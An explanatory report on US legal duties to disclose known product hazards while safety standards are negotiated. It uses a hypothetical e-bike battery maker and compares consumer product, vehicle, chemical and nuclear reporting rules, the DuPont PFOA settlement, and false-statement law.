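# Disclosure of known hazards while a safety standard is being negotiated

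## How a standard is negotiated, and who may know of a hazard meanwhile

Products stay on sale while officials, companies and legislators negotiate safety standards for them, which in the United States often takes years. If a firm or government agency learns of a danger relevant to the standard during that time, the law determines whom it must tell, how soon, and what it may keep to itself. A *known hazard* is a danger of which a firm or agency has evidence, whether or not it has finished investigating. A *pending standard* is a binding rule, statute or voluntary standard that is still being drafted or negotiated.

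A hypothetical company makes replacement battery packs for electric bicycles. On July 27, 2026, its laboratory finds that the battery management system, the circuit that controls charging, lets a pack recharge while its cells are still dangerously hot from a ride. Two packs returned by customers show scorching where this fault would cause it. Nobody outside the company knows about the fault. Meanwhile, the company's trade association is pressing the federal regulator over the terms of a safety standard for these batteries.

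### From informal talks to a final rule

The company is invented, but the standard and the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), are real. The CPSC is writing the standard by *rulemaking*, in which an agency proposes a rule, takes public comment and issues a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the minimum steps, and an agency's own statute may add others.

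Before any official text exists, agency staff meet companies, order tests and consult engineers. The agency may also publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which a research guide from FSU Law describes as a way to gather information before the agency decides whether to go ahead. For batteries, this early stage included a 2023 forum on fires in "micromobility" products (e-bikes, e-scooters, hoverboards and similar vehicles). *Statement of Commissioner Alexander Hoehn-Saric* (2025) credited the forum with drawing attention to cheap, badly made batteries.

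Before an agency publishes a proposed rule, companies can talk to officials in private with little formality. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, sees little need for restrictions then; its *Recommendation 2014-4* (2014) ties the proper safeguards to the stage the rulemaking has reached. Murphy (2014) is more concerned about this early period. Taking part from the first conversations through to a court challenge is expensive, which Murphy thinks favors corporate interests. Murphy's modest remedy is for agencies to promptly post any communication that bears on the merits of a possible rule, even if no proposal exists yet. Murphy concedes that this would not change the imbalance of resources.

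The agency then publishes its proposal. Section 553 of the Act requires a notice that gives the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or a description of the issues (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). Before publication, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the drafts of many important rules, generally within 90 days (Harvard EELP, *Regulatory Process Summary*, 2025).

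The battery proposal took much longer to appear. The CPSC voted 3 to 2 on April 30, 2025 to publish it, but the text did not come out until June 24, 2026. In a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, senators protested that the notice had not appeared as the Commission had directed and asked who had ordered its withdrawal. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Industry now can comment on CPSC proposed e-mobility device, battery testing standards* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a new procedure created by an executive order.

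CPSC's *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (2026) lists 227 incidents from 2019 through 2023 that the rule might have prevented. Ninety of these incidents involved a total of 39 deaths and 181 injuries.

Publication opens the comment period, in which anyone may submit data, views or arguments. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum length for this period, but the government's *Reg Map* (2020) notes that an executive order recommends at least 60 days. The CPSC took comments until August 24, 2026. Its statute also entitles commenters to present their case orally if they ask, and the Commission held a hearing in October.

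The *rulemaking record* consists of the documents, data and comments on which the agency bases its rule, and a court that later reviews the rule works from that record. Private contacts after a proposal is published are a concern because, if an official hears something important off the record, other participants cannot check or answer it, and the court may never see it. ACUS observes that some agencies have dealt with this by disclosing significant new information and reopening the comment period. Doing so can delay a rule considerably, which may not bother a firm that would rather have no rule.

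Finally, the agency issues the rule. It must respond to the comments, and the rule ordinarily takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, according to the Office of the Federal Register. The CPSC's statute also requires the Commission to find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. The Administrative Procedure Act makes an exception for emergencies, allowing an agency to skip notice and comment where it finds good cause to think them impracticable or contrary to the public interest.

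### Voluntary standards and bills

Industry standards bodies such as UL write many safety standards that never go through a government agency. Such a body convenes a committee of manufacturers, testing laboratories and other interested parties, which drafts a standard, votes on it and revises it every few years. The Administrative Procedure Act does not govern the committee, and a manufacturer does not break the law merely by ignoring the standard.

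The CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard, and may not issue a mandatory rule, if the standard would adequately reduce a risk and most products are likely to comply with it. The battery proposal therefore depends on whether three UL standards meet these conditions: UL 2849 for e-bike electrical systems, UL 2272 for scooters and similar devices, and UL 2271 for battery packs sold separately. The CPSC's preliminary view is that all three are inadequate and that micromobility products as a whole do not substantially comply with them. It proposes to add requirements to the three standards and make the result mandatory. The text a standards committee negotiates may therefore become part of a federal rule or prevent the CPSC from issuing one.

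In Congress, members introduce a bill, a committee amends it, each chamber votes, and the President signs or vetoes it. Congress has no equivalent of the comment docket. Companies deal with members and their staff, largely out of public view, and the text can change at any point. The battery bill has taken more than three years. Representative Ritchie Torres introduced the first version in March 2023. The House passed it the following year, but the Senate did not act, and it lapsed with that Congress. According to the Bronx Times' *Federal e-bike battery safety bill advances after deadly fires in the Bronx*, Torres and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand reintroduced their companion bills in February 2025, the House voted for the measure 365 to 42 that April, and the Senate passed it unanimously on November 19, 2026. In early December it still awaited the President's signature.

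If the lithium-ion battery bill becomes law, the CPSC will have 180 days to set a binding standard, according to *Gillibrand, Schumer Pass Lithium-Ion Battery Bill To Prevent Future Deadly Fires* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. So in the autumn of 2026, the same hazard was the subject of both a bill and a proposed rule based on three voluntary standards. A battery company could have been negotiating over the bill, the rule and the standards in the same week.

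### Who has to hear about the battery

The invented company could warn the regulator, legislators, the people exposed to the hazard, and the public. Whether it must do so is a separate question for each.

A manufacturer that knows of a hazard while a standard is being negotiated almost certainly has to tell the regulator. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, as published on govinfo, requires a manufacturer to "immediately inform the Commission" of a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The provision excuses the manufacturer only if it has actual knowledge that the Commission already has adequate information. This is a *duty to volunteer*, meaning a duty to disclose a hazard without being asked.

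Such a duty has a *reporting trigger*, the kind and strength of evidence that makes a report legally due, and a *reporting clock*, the time allowed between the trigger and the report. Under the CPSC regulation on timing, "immediately" means within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the defect or risk exists. A firm that is unsure may investigate first, but normally for no more than ten days. Two scorched packs and a laboratory result that explains them may well satisfy the trigger on July 27. Even if the company investigates, its report is due in the first half of August unless it can justify taking longer. The comment period on the battery rule is still open then, but that does not give the company extra time.

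Legislators are in a weaker position because Section 15(b) requires companies to report hazards only to the Commission. A company lobbyist could go through the battery bill line by line with a senator, and that section would not oblige the lobbyist to mention the scorched packs. Whether the lobbyist may deny that they exist is a separate question. The bill would require the CPSC, not companies, to inform Congress about battery fires and other hazards.

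People other than the company's customers are also exposed to the hazard. On October 28, 2026, an e-bike battery exploded at night on the eleventh floor of an apartment building in the Mott Haven section of the Bronx. The fire killed four people, including an eleven-year-old and two teenagers. The bike had been a gift to the children's father. A duty to notify only the person who paid for it would have missed everyone in that apartment.

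Under the federal statute, warnings to consumers generally come through the regulator. Once a hazard has come to light, the Commission can order manufacturers to notify consumers and to provide repairs or refunds, according to the regulation as reproduced by Lexaris, a private legal database. Companies often agree to a recall before the Commission issues an order. State product liability law may separately hold a manufacturer responsible for failing to warn users. This duty has different beneficiaries from the duty to report to the Commission, and different bodies enforce it. A report to the Commission does not necessarily discharge the duty to warn users.

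The company's report does not automatically become public. Section 6 of the Act, also on govinfo, forbids the Commission to disclose trade secrets and similar business information. Before releasing anything from which the public could readily identify the manufacturer, the Commission must give the firm a chance to mark the material as confidential. The company may therefore have done everything section 15(b) requires by mid-August while other riders, rival manufacturers and most of the people commenting on the proposed rule still do not know about the hazard.

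### When the party with the evidence is also bargaining

The laboratory result matters not only to the owners of those packs, because it bears on a disputed part of the rule. Among other requirements, the CPSC wants to add to UL 2271 a test of whether the battery management system blocks charging when a pack's cells are too hot after discharge. The invented company's pack could meet the existing UL standard and still have the fault.

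PeopleForBikes, a bicycle industry group, addressed such additions at the October hearing. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News (2026) reported in *PeopleForBikes meets with CPSC about concerns over e-motos, battery standards* that the group supported stronger safety standards but urged the Commission to gather more supporting data and to adopt the UL standards without modification. Nothing suggests that PeopleForBikes was withholding evidence of a fault, and requests for better data are ordinary in comments. The same request would look different coming from the invented company, which would be asking the regulator to gather data it already had in its own laboratory.

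Withholding reports of fires would also distort the Commission's analysis of the rule. The Commission must weigh benefits against costs, but its figure of 227 incidents covers only those it knows about, so every unreported fire makes the benefits look smaller. Publicity can make them look larger, because a manufacturer whose packs already pass the extra test has a strong incentive to publicize a competitor's fires while the comment period is open. A delay in reporting isn't always strategic, since early test results are sometimes wrong and a false alarm could both push a rule in the wrong direction and ruin a small company. The regulation allows a short period for investigation as a compromise between those risks.

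Agencies, too, can know of a hazard while a standard is being negotiated. *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman* (2026) described the battery hazards as well documented and the Commission as aware of numerous catastrophic incidents. Much of that documentation predates the fourteen months for which the proposal was stalled. The general danger was at least public by then, since the Commission had held a forum on it. A fault in one company's charging circuit is a harder case, because only that company and perhaps a few officials know about it.

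The battery example suggests that under US law, duties to disclose generally depend on the hazard, and negotiating a standard neither creates nor suspends them. Section 15(b) would apply in the same way if the laboratory finding had come at the time of the 2023 forum, during the months when the approved proposal sat unpublished, or in the week of the Senate vote. Adopting the standard can change the duty to report, because failure to comply becomes a reporting trigger in its own right once a mandatory rule takes effect or the Commission formally relies on a voluntary standard, but not while the standard is still a draft.

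If that is right, a company cannot put off a report because talks are at a delicate point, but the talks also do not create a duty to report where no statute imposes one, however badly the people drafting the standard need the evidence. The battery company is an easy case because Congress wrote section 15(b) for consumer products. Harder cases are the battery fire in a crash-tested Chevrolet Volt during the fuel economy talks of 2011, where the regulator itself held the evidence, and the AI agent incidents of 2026, which no federal statute like section 15(b) covered.

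## When a firm must report a hazard to its regulator

The battery company's duty to report is similar to those for vehicles, chemicals and nuclear components. Congress created all four duties between 1966 and 1976. They differ in their triggers, deadlines, penalties and public access to the reports. Recent laws on AI incidents have the same basic parts.

### Four duties to volunteer

Vehicle law relies most on the manufacturer's own judgment. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and "decides in good faith that the defect is related to motor vehicle safety" must notify owners, purchasers, dealers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which acts for the Secretary of Transportation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) gives the manufacturer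 five working days from that decision to notify NHTSA.

A consumer product company must report when its information reasonably supports the conclusion that a reportable defect or risk exists, even if the company has not reached that conclusion or disagrees with it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* lets a company deny, in the report it files, that its product is dangerous. This makes it easier to report early, because the company does not have to concede anything that an injured customer could later quote in court.

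Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act uses similar wording for chemicals. Anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The statute does not define "immediately." EPA's June 2003 guidance set the limit at 30 calendar days, up from 15 working days in its 1978 policy. Firms must report emergency contamination incidents at once.

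EPA and the CPSC treat a product's usefulness differently. A knife can injure its user, but under the CPSC's regulation its sharpness is not a defect, because the knife would be useless without it. Under EPA's guidance on section 8(e), a company must consider how serious and how likely the harm would be, and may not weigh the risk against the chemical's economic or social value.

For nuclear components, the duty to report falls on individuals as well as firms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* requires a director or responsible officer to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when they obtain information that reasonably indicates a defect or a relevant breach of the rules. The threshold is fairly high, because the problem must be able to create a "substantial safety hazard," meaning a loss of safety function serious enough to cause a major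 reduction in the protection of the public.

The table compares the four regimes. The penalty sums are the base amounts in the statutes, which the agencies periodically raise for inflation.

| | Vehicles | Consumer products | Chemicals | Nuclear components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 49 U.S.C. 30118; 49 CFR Part 573 | Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b); 16 CFR Part 1115 | Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e); EPA guidance of 2003 | 10 CFR Part 21 |
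| Trigger | Manufacturer learns of a defect and decides it is safety-related, or finds a breach of a standard | Information reasonably supports the conclusion that a reportable defect, risk or breach exists | Information reasonably supports the conclusion that a substantial risk exists | Information reasonably indicates a defect or breach linked to a substantial safety hazard |
| Time to investigate | No fixed limit before the decision | Normally up to 10 working days | No separate allowance | Up to 60 days, or an interim report by then |
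| Clock | 5 working days | 24 hours | 30 calendar days; emergencies at once | 5 working days to inform an officer, then 2 days for first notice and 30 for a written report |
| Recipient | NHTSA, owners, purchasers and dealers | CPSC | EPA | NRC |
| Public access | NHTSA publishes recall reports | Generally none until staff reach a preliminary view of the hazard | Public, except for valid claims of business confidentiality | NRC generally publishes reports |
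| Maximum civil penalty | $21,000 per violation; $105 million for a related series | $100,000 per violation; $15 million for a related series | $37,500 per violation per day | $100,000 per violation per day |

Public access to hazard reports matters a great deal while a standard is pending. A report to NHTSA normally leads to a public recall, and the U.S. Code requires the manufacturer to notify owners within a reasonable time, so rival manufacturers and consumer groups can cite the defect in their comments on a proposed rule. The CPSC does not routinely release reports until its staff have made a preliminary determination about the hazard, and its statute also restricts what it may release afterwards. A report to the CPSC is therefore a *confidential report*, one that an agency receives but must by law keep from the public, at least at first.

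Criminal liability also varies. Willful violations of the nuclear reporting rules can be crimes, as can knowing and willful violations of the consumer product duty. Under vehicle law, misleading NHTSA about a defect that kills or seriously injures someone can also be a crime. However, a person who did not know that the violation would lead to such an accident can avoid criminal penalties by correcting a false or missing report within 30 days (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

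### Knowledge that the law attributes to a firm

If reporting duties depended only on what a firm actually knew, firms would have a reason not to look for hazards. Regulators therefore rely on *constructive knowledge*, which the law attributes to a firm because a reasonable firm would have had it.

The CPSC treats a company as having information once that information reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance, even if senior managers have not heard about it. It ordinarily allows at most five working days for the information to reach the chief executive or whoever is responsible for safety reports. It also treats the company as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, companies should evaluate engineering data, design changes, lawsuits, independent tests and requests from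 retailers to return products. Evidence from sales abroad may also be relevant.

Suppose three customers had written to the battery company in May 2026 about packs that were too hot to touch, and customer service had mailed replacements without asking for the old packs back. The laboratory did not find the charging fault until July 27. But if an ordinary check of the complaints would have revealed the fault in June, the CPSC could treat the report as due in June.

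Constructive knowledge is harder to apply under the vehicle statute, because the duty to report depends partly on a decision by the manufacturer. Read literally, the statute would let a manufacturer avoid reporting indefinitely by putting off that decision. A federal district court rejected that reading in *United States v. General Motors* (1983), concluding that the duty also arises when a manufacturer should have determined that its vehicles had a safety-related defect. EPA's guidance on chemicals similarly covers information that a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to have.

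Constructive knowledge matters least in the nuclear rules. The 60 days allowed for evaluation begin at "discovery," which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as completing the documentation that first identifies a potentially hazardous deviation from technical requirements. An engineer might find a cracked valve several weeks before anyone finishes the paperwork, and the 60 days would not begin until the paperwork was finished.

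A firm that leaves the form unfinished still risks a penalty. Firms must have procedures for evaluating deviations as soon as practicable, and the NRC can penalize licensees and various applicants for failing to comply. Dedicating entities (companies that check ordinary commercial parts before nuclear plants use them for safety functions) can face enforcement action simply for failing to identify and evaluate deviations. Even so, the NRC would have to show that the firm's procedures or conduct were inadequate, which is harder than showing that it missed a deadline. The civil penalty specifically for individual directors and officers applies only if they "knowingly and consciously" failed to give notice.

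Setting the standard of knowledge too low has drawbacks, because early evidence can mislead and a company that reports every possible warning sign could make the useful reports harder to find. The CPSC still urges companies to report when in doubt, partly because the likelihood and severity of injuries are usually unclear when a defect first appears. Companies are allowed to deny in their reports that a hazard exists, so a false alarm harms them less than it would if they had to admit to a hazard.

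### How an investigation postpones the report

Firms have 24 hours to report to the CPSC and five working days to report to NHTSA, but comparing these deadlines can be misleading because both periods can begin after an investigation. The CPSC normally allows ten working days for investigation, then assumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found. If the company finds reportable information on the third day, the 24 hours start then, even if the investigation continues.

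A nuclear supplier can take much longer. If it finished documenting a deviation on July 27, 2026, it would have until September 25 to evaluate it. If it found a defect, it would have to inform the responsible officer by October 2 and give the NRC initial notice by October 4. If it could not finish the evaluation in time, it would have to send the NRC an interim report by September 25, describing the deviation and stating when it expected to finish. The NRC could therefore hear about an unfinished evaluation nine days before it heard about one completed on the last permitted day.

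A supplier that decides it lacks the expertise to evaluate a deviation must instead inform its purchasers or the affected plants within five working days of that decision, so that they can evaluate it themselves. Those best able to judge the danger therefore learn of it before anyone has established that the problem must be reported.

NHTSA sets no deadline for a vehicle manufacturer to complete its investigation, but it requires the defect report to include a chronology of the main events behind the decision, with the dates on which warranty claims, field reports and other information arrived. The CPSC asks for a similar account in its full reports. A company that reports late must therefore supply much of the evidence that it was late, although its chronology may be incomplete.

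In the TREAD Act, Congress also required vehicle manufacturers to send information to NHTSA before they decide that a defect exists. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) implemented this early warning requirement. NHTSA can then notice a pattern that the manufacturer has missed or would prefer not to acknowledge.

A manufacturer may also argue that an acknowledged defect is too minor to matter for safety and ask NHTSA to exempt it from the recall requirements. It must still report the defect on time and state in the report that it intends to seek an exemption. It then has 30 days to file the petition. This process can delay notices to owners, but not the report to NHTSA.

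### The same evidence, due on different days

Suppose the battery company sells the same replacement pack for e-bikes and for a road-legal electric motorcycle. Packs for e-bikes are consumer products, and packs for the motorcycle are vehicle equipment. The laboratory result of Monday, July 27 reaches the executive responsible for safety reports that afternoon, and the company opens an investigation. Its safety committee meets on Tuesday, August 25 and decides that the charging fault is safety-related.

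The company should report the e-bike packs to the CPSC by July 28 if the laboratory result and the two scorched packs already support the conclusion that a reportable defect exists. If it was reasonable to investigate first, the ten working days end on August 10 and the report is due on August 11. If the result had taken the full five working days to reach the executive, the company might argue for August 18.

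For the motorcycle packs, the five working days to report run from the committee's decision on August 25 and end on September 1. On this schedule, the CPSC would have the evidence before the comment period on the battery rule closed on August 24, and NHTSA would get it about a week after.

NHTSA would not have to accept August 25 as the starting point. If it could show that the company should have recognized the safety defect on July 27, the report would have been due on August 3. The company's CPSC filing could help NHTSA make that case by showing what the company knew by August 11. The company could answer that it had filed as a precaution and denied the hazard. The strength of that answer would depend on what its engineers had written in the meantime.

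### Reporting during a rulemaking

None of the four regimes suspends the duty to report because an agency is writing a rule on the same subject. They also do not create a general duty to report hazards to help the people negotiating a standard, although some provisions come close.

The CPSC pauses the duty to report in one narrow case, which involves voluntary standards that it relies on instead of issuing a rule. If the standards body makes a substantive safety revision to such a standard, the CPSC must decide which version to rely on. Until it does, a company need not report a product for noncompliance if the product meets either version. The pause does not cover defects or unreasonable risks of serious injury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, even a product that meets a mandatory standard may have a defect that the company must report. The battery company therefore could not justify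 withholding a report on the grounds that it complied with UL 2271 or that the CPSC had yet to settle the additional requirements.

The nuclear rules come closest to imposing an additional duty to report because of a rulemaking. The NRC approves standard reactor designs by issuing design certification rules, so a company that applies for certification is in effect asking for a rule about its own product. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, applicants must report defects while the application is pending and face civil penalties if they do not. This duty comes from applying, so a competitor does not acquire it by commenting on the proposed certification.

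Vehicle manufacturers must report failures to meet an "applicable" safety standard that NHTSA has prescribed, but not failures to meet a proposed one. They must also report safety-related defects, whether or not a standard exists. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act does not mention pending rules.

The consumer product, chemical and nuclear regimes all excuse a firm from reporting a hazard if it knows the agency already has the information. The chromium producer Elementis invoked that exception in a dispute with EPA. The CPSC applies it strictly. Its staff must have received the details that a proper report would contain, so far as they are available, or must have told the company that they have enough. A general remark about a hazard in comments on a proposed rule would hardly ever meet that test. The nuclear exception requires the firm to have actual knowledge that someone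 has notified the NRC of the defect in writing, and a sufficiently detailed comment letter might satisfy it.

The nuclear reporting rules were open to change in 2026. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists Part 21 among the regulations that a proposed licensing rule for microreactors would affect. Comments on that proposal closed on June 15, with a final rule expected in January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). As of July 10, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* still contained the 60-day evaluation period and the two-day notice. Suppliers could lobby for different rules that summer, but they still had to meet the existing deadlines.

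### DuPont and PFOA

EPA's case against DuPont concerned reports that the agency considered up to two decades late. DuPont used PFOA, a highly persistent industrial chemical, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. By the mid-1980s the company had detected PFOA in public water supplies near the plant. By 1991 it had information that concentrations in the water exceeded its own guideline for community exposure.

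EPA received much of this evidence in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of local people. In July 2004 EPA filed an administrative complaint charging that DuPont had violated section 8(e) by withholding what it knew about the contaminated water and the chemical's transfer to the fetus. EPA also charged the company under a hazardous waste law with failing to provide toxicological information the agency had requested in 1997.

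DuPont and EPA disagreed mainly about what triggered the duty to report. DuPont denied breaking the law and maintained that PFOA had no known effects on human health. If that was right, finding the chemical in blood or water might not have supported a conclusion that it posed a substantial risk. EPA thought evidence of human exposure was reportable given what animal studies had already shown about the chemical's toxicity. EPA's position seems stronger, since section 8(e) covers information that reasonably supports a conclusion about risk, and a firm that waited for proof of injury would be reporting harm that had already happened. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the question.

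For most of the time that DuPont withheld the information, no PFOA standard was being negotiated. In April 2003, however, EPA invited companies to negotiate enforceable agreements on testing PFOA and related chemicals, and DuPont took part. In 2004, while those talks were under way, the company obtained blood test results from 12 people who lived near the plant. EPA filed a second complaint that December, alleging that DuPont had failed to report these results promptly. In EPA's view, taking part in talks about the chemical did not relieve the company of its duty to report new evidence about it.

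The December 2005 settlement resolved eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e), including some that EPA had added after its original complaints. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million civil penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, for a total of $16.5 million. Of the project money, $5 million was for research into whether related chemicals break down into PFOA, and $1.25 million was for science education in local schools. DuPont did not admit liability.

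EPA said DuPont's penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental statute. Yet the whole settlement came to less than 0.1 percent of DuPont's annual sales, which exceeded $25 billion. A company that compared this sum with the cost of giving up a profitable chemical would have had little financial reason to report, although it would also have had to consider private lawsuits.

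### Customers and investors

The separate duty to warn customers can continue after a sale. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, describes when it does. A restatement summarizes legal principles for courts to adopt or reject. State courts differ over Section 10, and some recognize no general duty to warn after a sale.

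Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. This requires that the seller knew, or reasonably should have known, that the product posed a substantial risk. The seller must also be able to identify the people at risk, assume that they are unaware of the risk, and reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

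The battery company could easily email customers who had registered their packs. It would have more trouble reaching someone who had bought a used bike for cash, though public notices might help. Section 10 sets no fixed deadline, and a court would not normally consider whether the company had acted reasonably until someone had been hurt. The CPSC can penalize a late report even if no one was hurt.

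The post-sale duty also requires less searching for hazards. According to the Restatement's commentary, constant monitoring is too burdensome for most products, though prescription drugs and medical devices are an important exception. Section 10 does not generally require a company to run a research program on every product it has sold, but a company that ignores complaints may still be liable because it should have known of the danger.

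Investors have a weaker claim to be told. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company whose subsidiary stored large quantities of high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, adopted a rule sharply limiting the sulfur in ships' fuel from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that demand for its storage had fallen, partly because the fuel oil market had declined, and its share price dropped by about 41 percent.

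Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. Moab argued that Macquarie had breached a separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requirement to disclose known trends and uncertainties, and that this silence itself violated Rule 10b-5(b). The Supreme Court unanimously held that the rule covers a *half-truth*, a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out, but not a pure omission, in which the company says nothing on the subject.

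Companies must still disclose known trends after the ruling, and the SEC can enforce that requirement. Under a different provision, investors can also sue over some pure omissions in the registration statements that companies file when they issue securities. But an investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must identify a statement that the missing information made misleading. If the battery company's shares were publicly traded, its silence about the July 27 result would not be enough to support such a claim. If it told investors in August that its packs had passed every test required by the UL standard, an investor could argue that omitting the charging fault made that statement a half-truth.

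## What a firm must say in the rulemaking and to legislators

Most of what a firm tells the people writing a safety standard is voluntary. US law generally lets the firm keep quiet but punishes it for lying. Half-truths are harder to judge.

### Silence in the rulemaking

Nobody has to comment on a proposed rule, and a firm that does is free to argue only its own side. Nobody has to answer an agency's published request for data either, unless another law requires it.

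The battery company could therefore have submitted no comment to the CPSC, or submitted a twenty-page comment on the cost of the hot-charging test without mentioning what its laboratory found on July 27. Either way, it would still have owed the Commission its confidential report under section 15(b).

An agency that needs more information than companies volunteer can sometimes compel them to produce it. The CPSC and EPA can both issue subpoenas, and a company must comply with a valid one.

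### Lies and concealment

The main federal law against lying to the government is section 1001 of the criminal code, *Statements or entries generally*. It makes it a crime, normally punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could influence the official decision, even if it did not. The law applies to unsworn as well as sworn statements, so it covers a comment letter or a remark in a meeting with agency staff.

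The section also punishes anyone who "conceals, or covers up by any trick, scheme, or device a material fact." The leading case, which concerned a golf trip, weighs against applying this to a company that leaves bad results out of its comments, although the words alone might seem to cover it.

David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. In 2002 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff invited him to Scotland, and Safavian asked the agency's ethics lawyers whether he could accept the flight. He told them that Abramoff had no business before the agency, but didn't mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two of the agency's properties. A jury convicted him of concealment, among other charges.

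In *United States of America v. David H. Safavian* (Randolph, 2008), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed Safavian's concealment convictions. It held that concealment is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact, and that the duty must come from a specific requirement to disclose specific information. The court found general ethical principles for civil servants too vague to give fair warning. It also rejected the prosecutors' argument that anyone who starts talking to the government must disclose everything relevant, refusing to make people choose "between saying everything and saying nothing."

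The court ordered a new trial on the false statement charges because the trial judge had wrongly excluded an expert on what "business" means to government contractors. If Safavian had used the word in that technical sense and what he said was literally true, he would have had a complete defense to those charges. A second jury convicted him of false statements and obstruction, and the appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011.

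For a decade after the 2008 ruling in Safavian's case, lawyers relied on it when clients approached officials voluntarily, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019). The ruling gives less protection when officials have said what they need to know. Gregory Craig's law firm had written a report for the government of Ukraine, and the Justice Department asked him about his contacts with the press to decide whether he had to register as a foreign agent. In *USA vs Gregory Craig*, a district court let a concealment charge go to trial, distinguishing Safavian's case because the statute, the registration form and the department's questions had all made clear to Craig which information mattered. The jury acquitted him in September 2019.

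A comment on a proposed rule is usually closer to Safavian's request for advice than to Craig's letters, because no form lists the facts a commenter must supply. A firm that already has a reporting duty faces more legal risk. *Concealment*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, gives the department's view that section 1001 covers half-truths "if there is a duty to speak the truth."

Suppose the battery company truthfully told the CPSC in August that its packs passed every test in UL 2271. If the company had already reported the charging fault, a concealment charge would make little sense. If it had not, prosecutors could argue that section 15(b) imposed the kind of specific duty to disclose that was missing in Safavian's case. They would still have to prove a willful trick, scheme or device, which takes more than silence. If the company instead wrote that no customer had ever returned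 a scorched pack, prosecutors would not need to show a duty to disclose, because the statement would be false.

### What changes when the listener is in Congress

The same false statement may not be a crime under section 1001 if the company's lobbyist says it to a senator. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hubbard v. United States* that the section did not apply to statements in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Lying to Congress* explains that most courts took the ruling to exclude statements to Congress as well. Congress restored coverage of those statements the following year, but only in part. Some supporters of a narrow law worried that a broader one would make people afraid to talk to their representatives.

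Under the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*, section 1001 covers false statements to the legislative branch in administrative matters, such as payment claims, and in documents that the law requires people to submit. It also covers false statements in "any investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, if the inquiry follows the chamber's rules. The act does not list ordinary lobbying.

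Section 1001 would probably not apply if the lobbyist falsely told a senator's aide in a private meeting that the company knew of no scorched packs. It would apply if the aide was working on an authorized committee investigation of battery fires. It is less clear whether the section covers a hearing on the battery bill, because prosecutors would have to show that the hearing was a "review." A witness who lies under oath can face a perjury charge whether or not section 1001 applies.

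Section 1505 of the criminal code, which deals with obstruction, covers more kinds of conduct but applies in fewer settings. It punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs an inquiry by either house of Congress or a congressional committee, or a pending proceeding before a federal agency. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, which includes making a misleading statement or withholding information. As Randolph noted, literal truth may therefore not be a complete defense to obstruction. If a committee asked a company for its failing test results and the company sent only the passing ones, it could be in serious legal trouble even if every page it sent was accurate.

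Section 1505 requires an improper purpose, which protects a witness who forgets something or reads a question narrowly. The inquiry must also belong to a body that the section covers. In *United States v. Bowser* (2018), a former congressional aide argued that the Office of Congressional Ethics was neither the House nor one of its committees, and the appeals court agreed in 2020. In agency proceedings, prosecutors have mostly used the section in investigations and enforcement cases, and it is less settled how far it applies to an ordinary comment period.

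Lobbying disclosure reveals little about what a firm tells officials about a hazard. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, registered lobbyists and their employers file quarterly reports with the House and Senate. The reports list the lobbyists, the bills and other issues they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and an estimate of the money involved. They do not have to name the members or officials the lobbyists met, or describe what anyone said. Comments filed in response to a Federal Register notice do not count as lobbying contacts. A chief executive who calls one senator about one bill would not normally count as a lobbyist.

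The battery company's report would therefore show that the company had spent money lobbying the Senate on the lithium-ion battery bill. It would not mention scorched packs, and would not have to. But because the law requires the report, a deliberate lie in it about which bills the company had lobbied on could violate section 1001.

### Vinyl chloride, 1973

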